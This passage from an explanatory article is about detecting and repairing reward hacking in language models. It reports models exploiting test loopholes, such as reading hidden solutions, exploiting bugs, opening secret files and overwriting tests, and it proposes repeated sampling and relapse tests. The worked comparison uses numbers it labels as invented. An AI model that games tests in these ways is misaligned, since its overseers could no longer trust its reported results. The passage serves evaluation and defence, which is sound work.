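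Roth and colleagues' games contain several such loopholes, including hidden solutions, bugs in the game's code and files with an opponent's private instructions. How often a model exploits one loophole is a poor guide to how often it exploits another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solutions but exploited bugs in 28 percent of its conversations. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60 percent of its conversations and the hidden solutions in 10 percent.

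A model that does not hack may have failed to find the loophole. In one version of the Wordle test, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked every time the prompt gave the location of the secret file, and never when they had to search for it. The developer should run each test a second time with an explicit instruction to look for exploits. If the model still finds none, its clean result without the instruction is weak evidence that the hack is gone. Opening a file is weaker evidence of hacking than using its contents, because a model may open files while exploring.

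**Tests should cover other kinds of task.** Seeded hacks can carry over to other programming benchmarks, and Anthropic's results show why chat and agentic work need separate tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides tasks in which a model must use tools over many steps. In its closest comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had been through reinforcement learning, hacked much more than its sibling DeepSeek-V3. Some tests should keep details of the training environment, such as file names and answer format, since these may bring the behaviour back.

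**Tests should sample the model repeatedly, at several temperatures.** *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. It found that knowledge that seemed to be gone when the model always chose the most probable token often reappeared when the model was sampled many times. One unlikely first token could be enough, because the model then gave the rest a high probability.

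The same could happen with a hack whose first step is to open the test file. Suppose the model chooses between that step and an honest one, and opens the file 0.1 percent of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 2 it would open the file about 3 percent of the time, and at 0.5 about one time in a million. The developer should test at the temperatures used in training and deployment, and at a higher one to look for rare behaviour.

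Reisizadeh and colleagues also give a way to estimate the risk over many attempts. If $c$ of $n$ rollouts on a problem are hacks, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them contains at least one is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two of 200 rollouts contain a hack, the hack rate is only 1 percent, but a random selection of 64 of those rollouts has a 54 percent chance of including at least one hack.

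With enough samples, even a model that lacks the knowledge can appear to have it. One question in the study was which number would replace 666 on a Polish bus route. A comparison model retrained without the relevant news articles gave the correct answer, 669, among its 64 samples, but it could have guessed. Likewise, a repaired model's rare hacks are informative only when compared with the never-hacked model's rate under the same conditions.

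### The relapse test

Two models can behave almost identically and still differ in how quickly they learn to misbehave. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's outputs in both languages until the outputs were nearly the same. When they later trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to match the same outputs had no such advantage.

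A relapse test applies this idea to reward hacking. The developer reopens the old loophole, resumes on-policy training, and counts the steps until hacking takes over. As in the test for lost plasticity, the repaired and never-hacked models need identical training conditions and several random seeds each. The runs must also be long enough for the never-hacked model to start hacking in most of them, because the repaired model's speed is compared with its speed.

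The never-hacked model is essential because the test itself teaches hacking. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a similar problem in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on some questions about invented authors, all written after the model's release. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it had never encountered. Someone testing an unlearned model this way could have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

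For the same reason, the relapse test should not include demonstrations of the hack. With on-policy training, the model has to produce the first hack itself, so the test is a better measure of what remains after the repair.

A second set of copies should continue training with the loophole closed. If attempts to use the old exploit become more common in these copies, something other than the reopened loophole is reinforcing them.

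### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has two candidate repairs for a model that used to overwrite its tests. For one, the developer closed the loophole and continued training. For the other, the developer returned to an early checkpoint and trained from there with the loophole closed. The developer now reopens the loophole and samples 20,000 rollouts from each resulting model without further training, then trains five copies of each for up to 200 steps.

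| Model | Hacks in 20,000 rollouts | Steps to onset in five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hacked | 10 (0.05%) | 95, 120, 140, 170, over 200 | 140 |
| Loophole closed, training continued | 20 (0.1%) | 18, 22, 25, 27, 34 | 25 |
| Rolled back, then trained | 11 (0.055%) | 90, 125, 150, 165, over 200 | 150 |

Before the relapse test, all three models look safe, with at most one hack in a thousand attempts. But the model that just continued training relapses more than five times as fast as the never-hacked one. All five of its runs reach onset before any of the never-hacked runs. If the two models were the same, the chance of this ordering would be 1 in 252.

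Part of the gap could come from the higher starting rate. In the two-action softmax model, doubling a rare hack's starting share halves its time to onset, which would cut the median from 140 steps to about 70. The observed median is 25, so counting hacks before training misses some of what the first period of hacking left behind. For instance, the model may have kept a version of the exploit that works on more problems, so that each rewarded hack raises the probability of others by more.

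The rolled-back model takes about as long to resume hacking as the never-hacked model takes to start. With only five runs, a modest difference is possible, but there is no sign of a large one. The old hack therefore no longer adds much to the risk that the environment already creates. Training the rolled-back model with the loophole open is still unsafe, since both models began hacking in four of five runs.

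The developer should delete the relapsed copies. The faster-relapsing model might be acceptable if it passes the other tests and needs no more reinforcement learning. If it does need more, a single flawed environment could bring the hack back within a few dozen steps, so the rolled-back model is the better choice.

If no early checkpoint exists, Lee and colleagues' work suggests the option of training a new or partly randomised network to imitate the repaired model. In their experiments, this made unwanted skills much slower to return, and the partly randomised version took 60 to 80 percent of the compute of retraining from scratch on filtered data. They tested it on unwanted knowledge and skills rather than reward hacks, so the new network would need its own relapse test.
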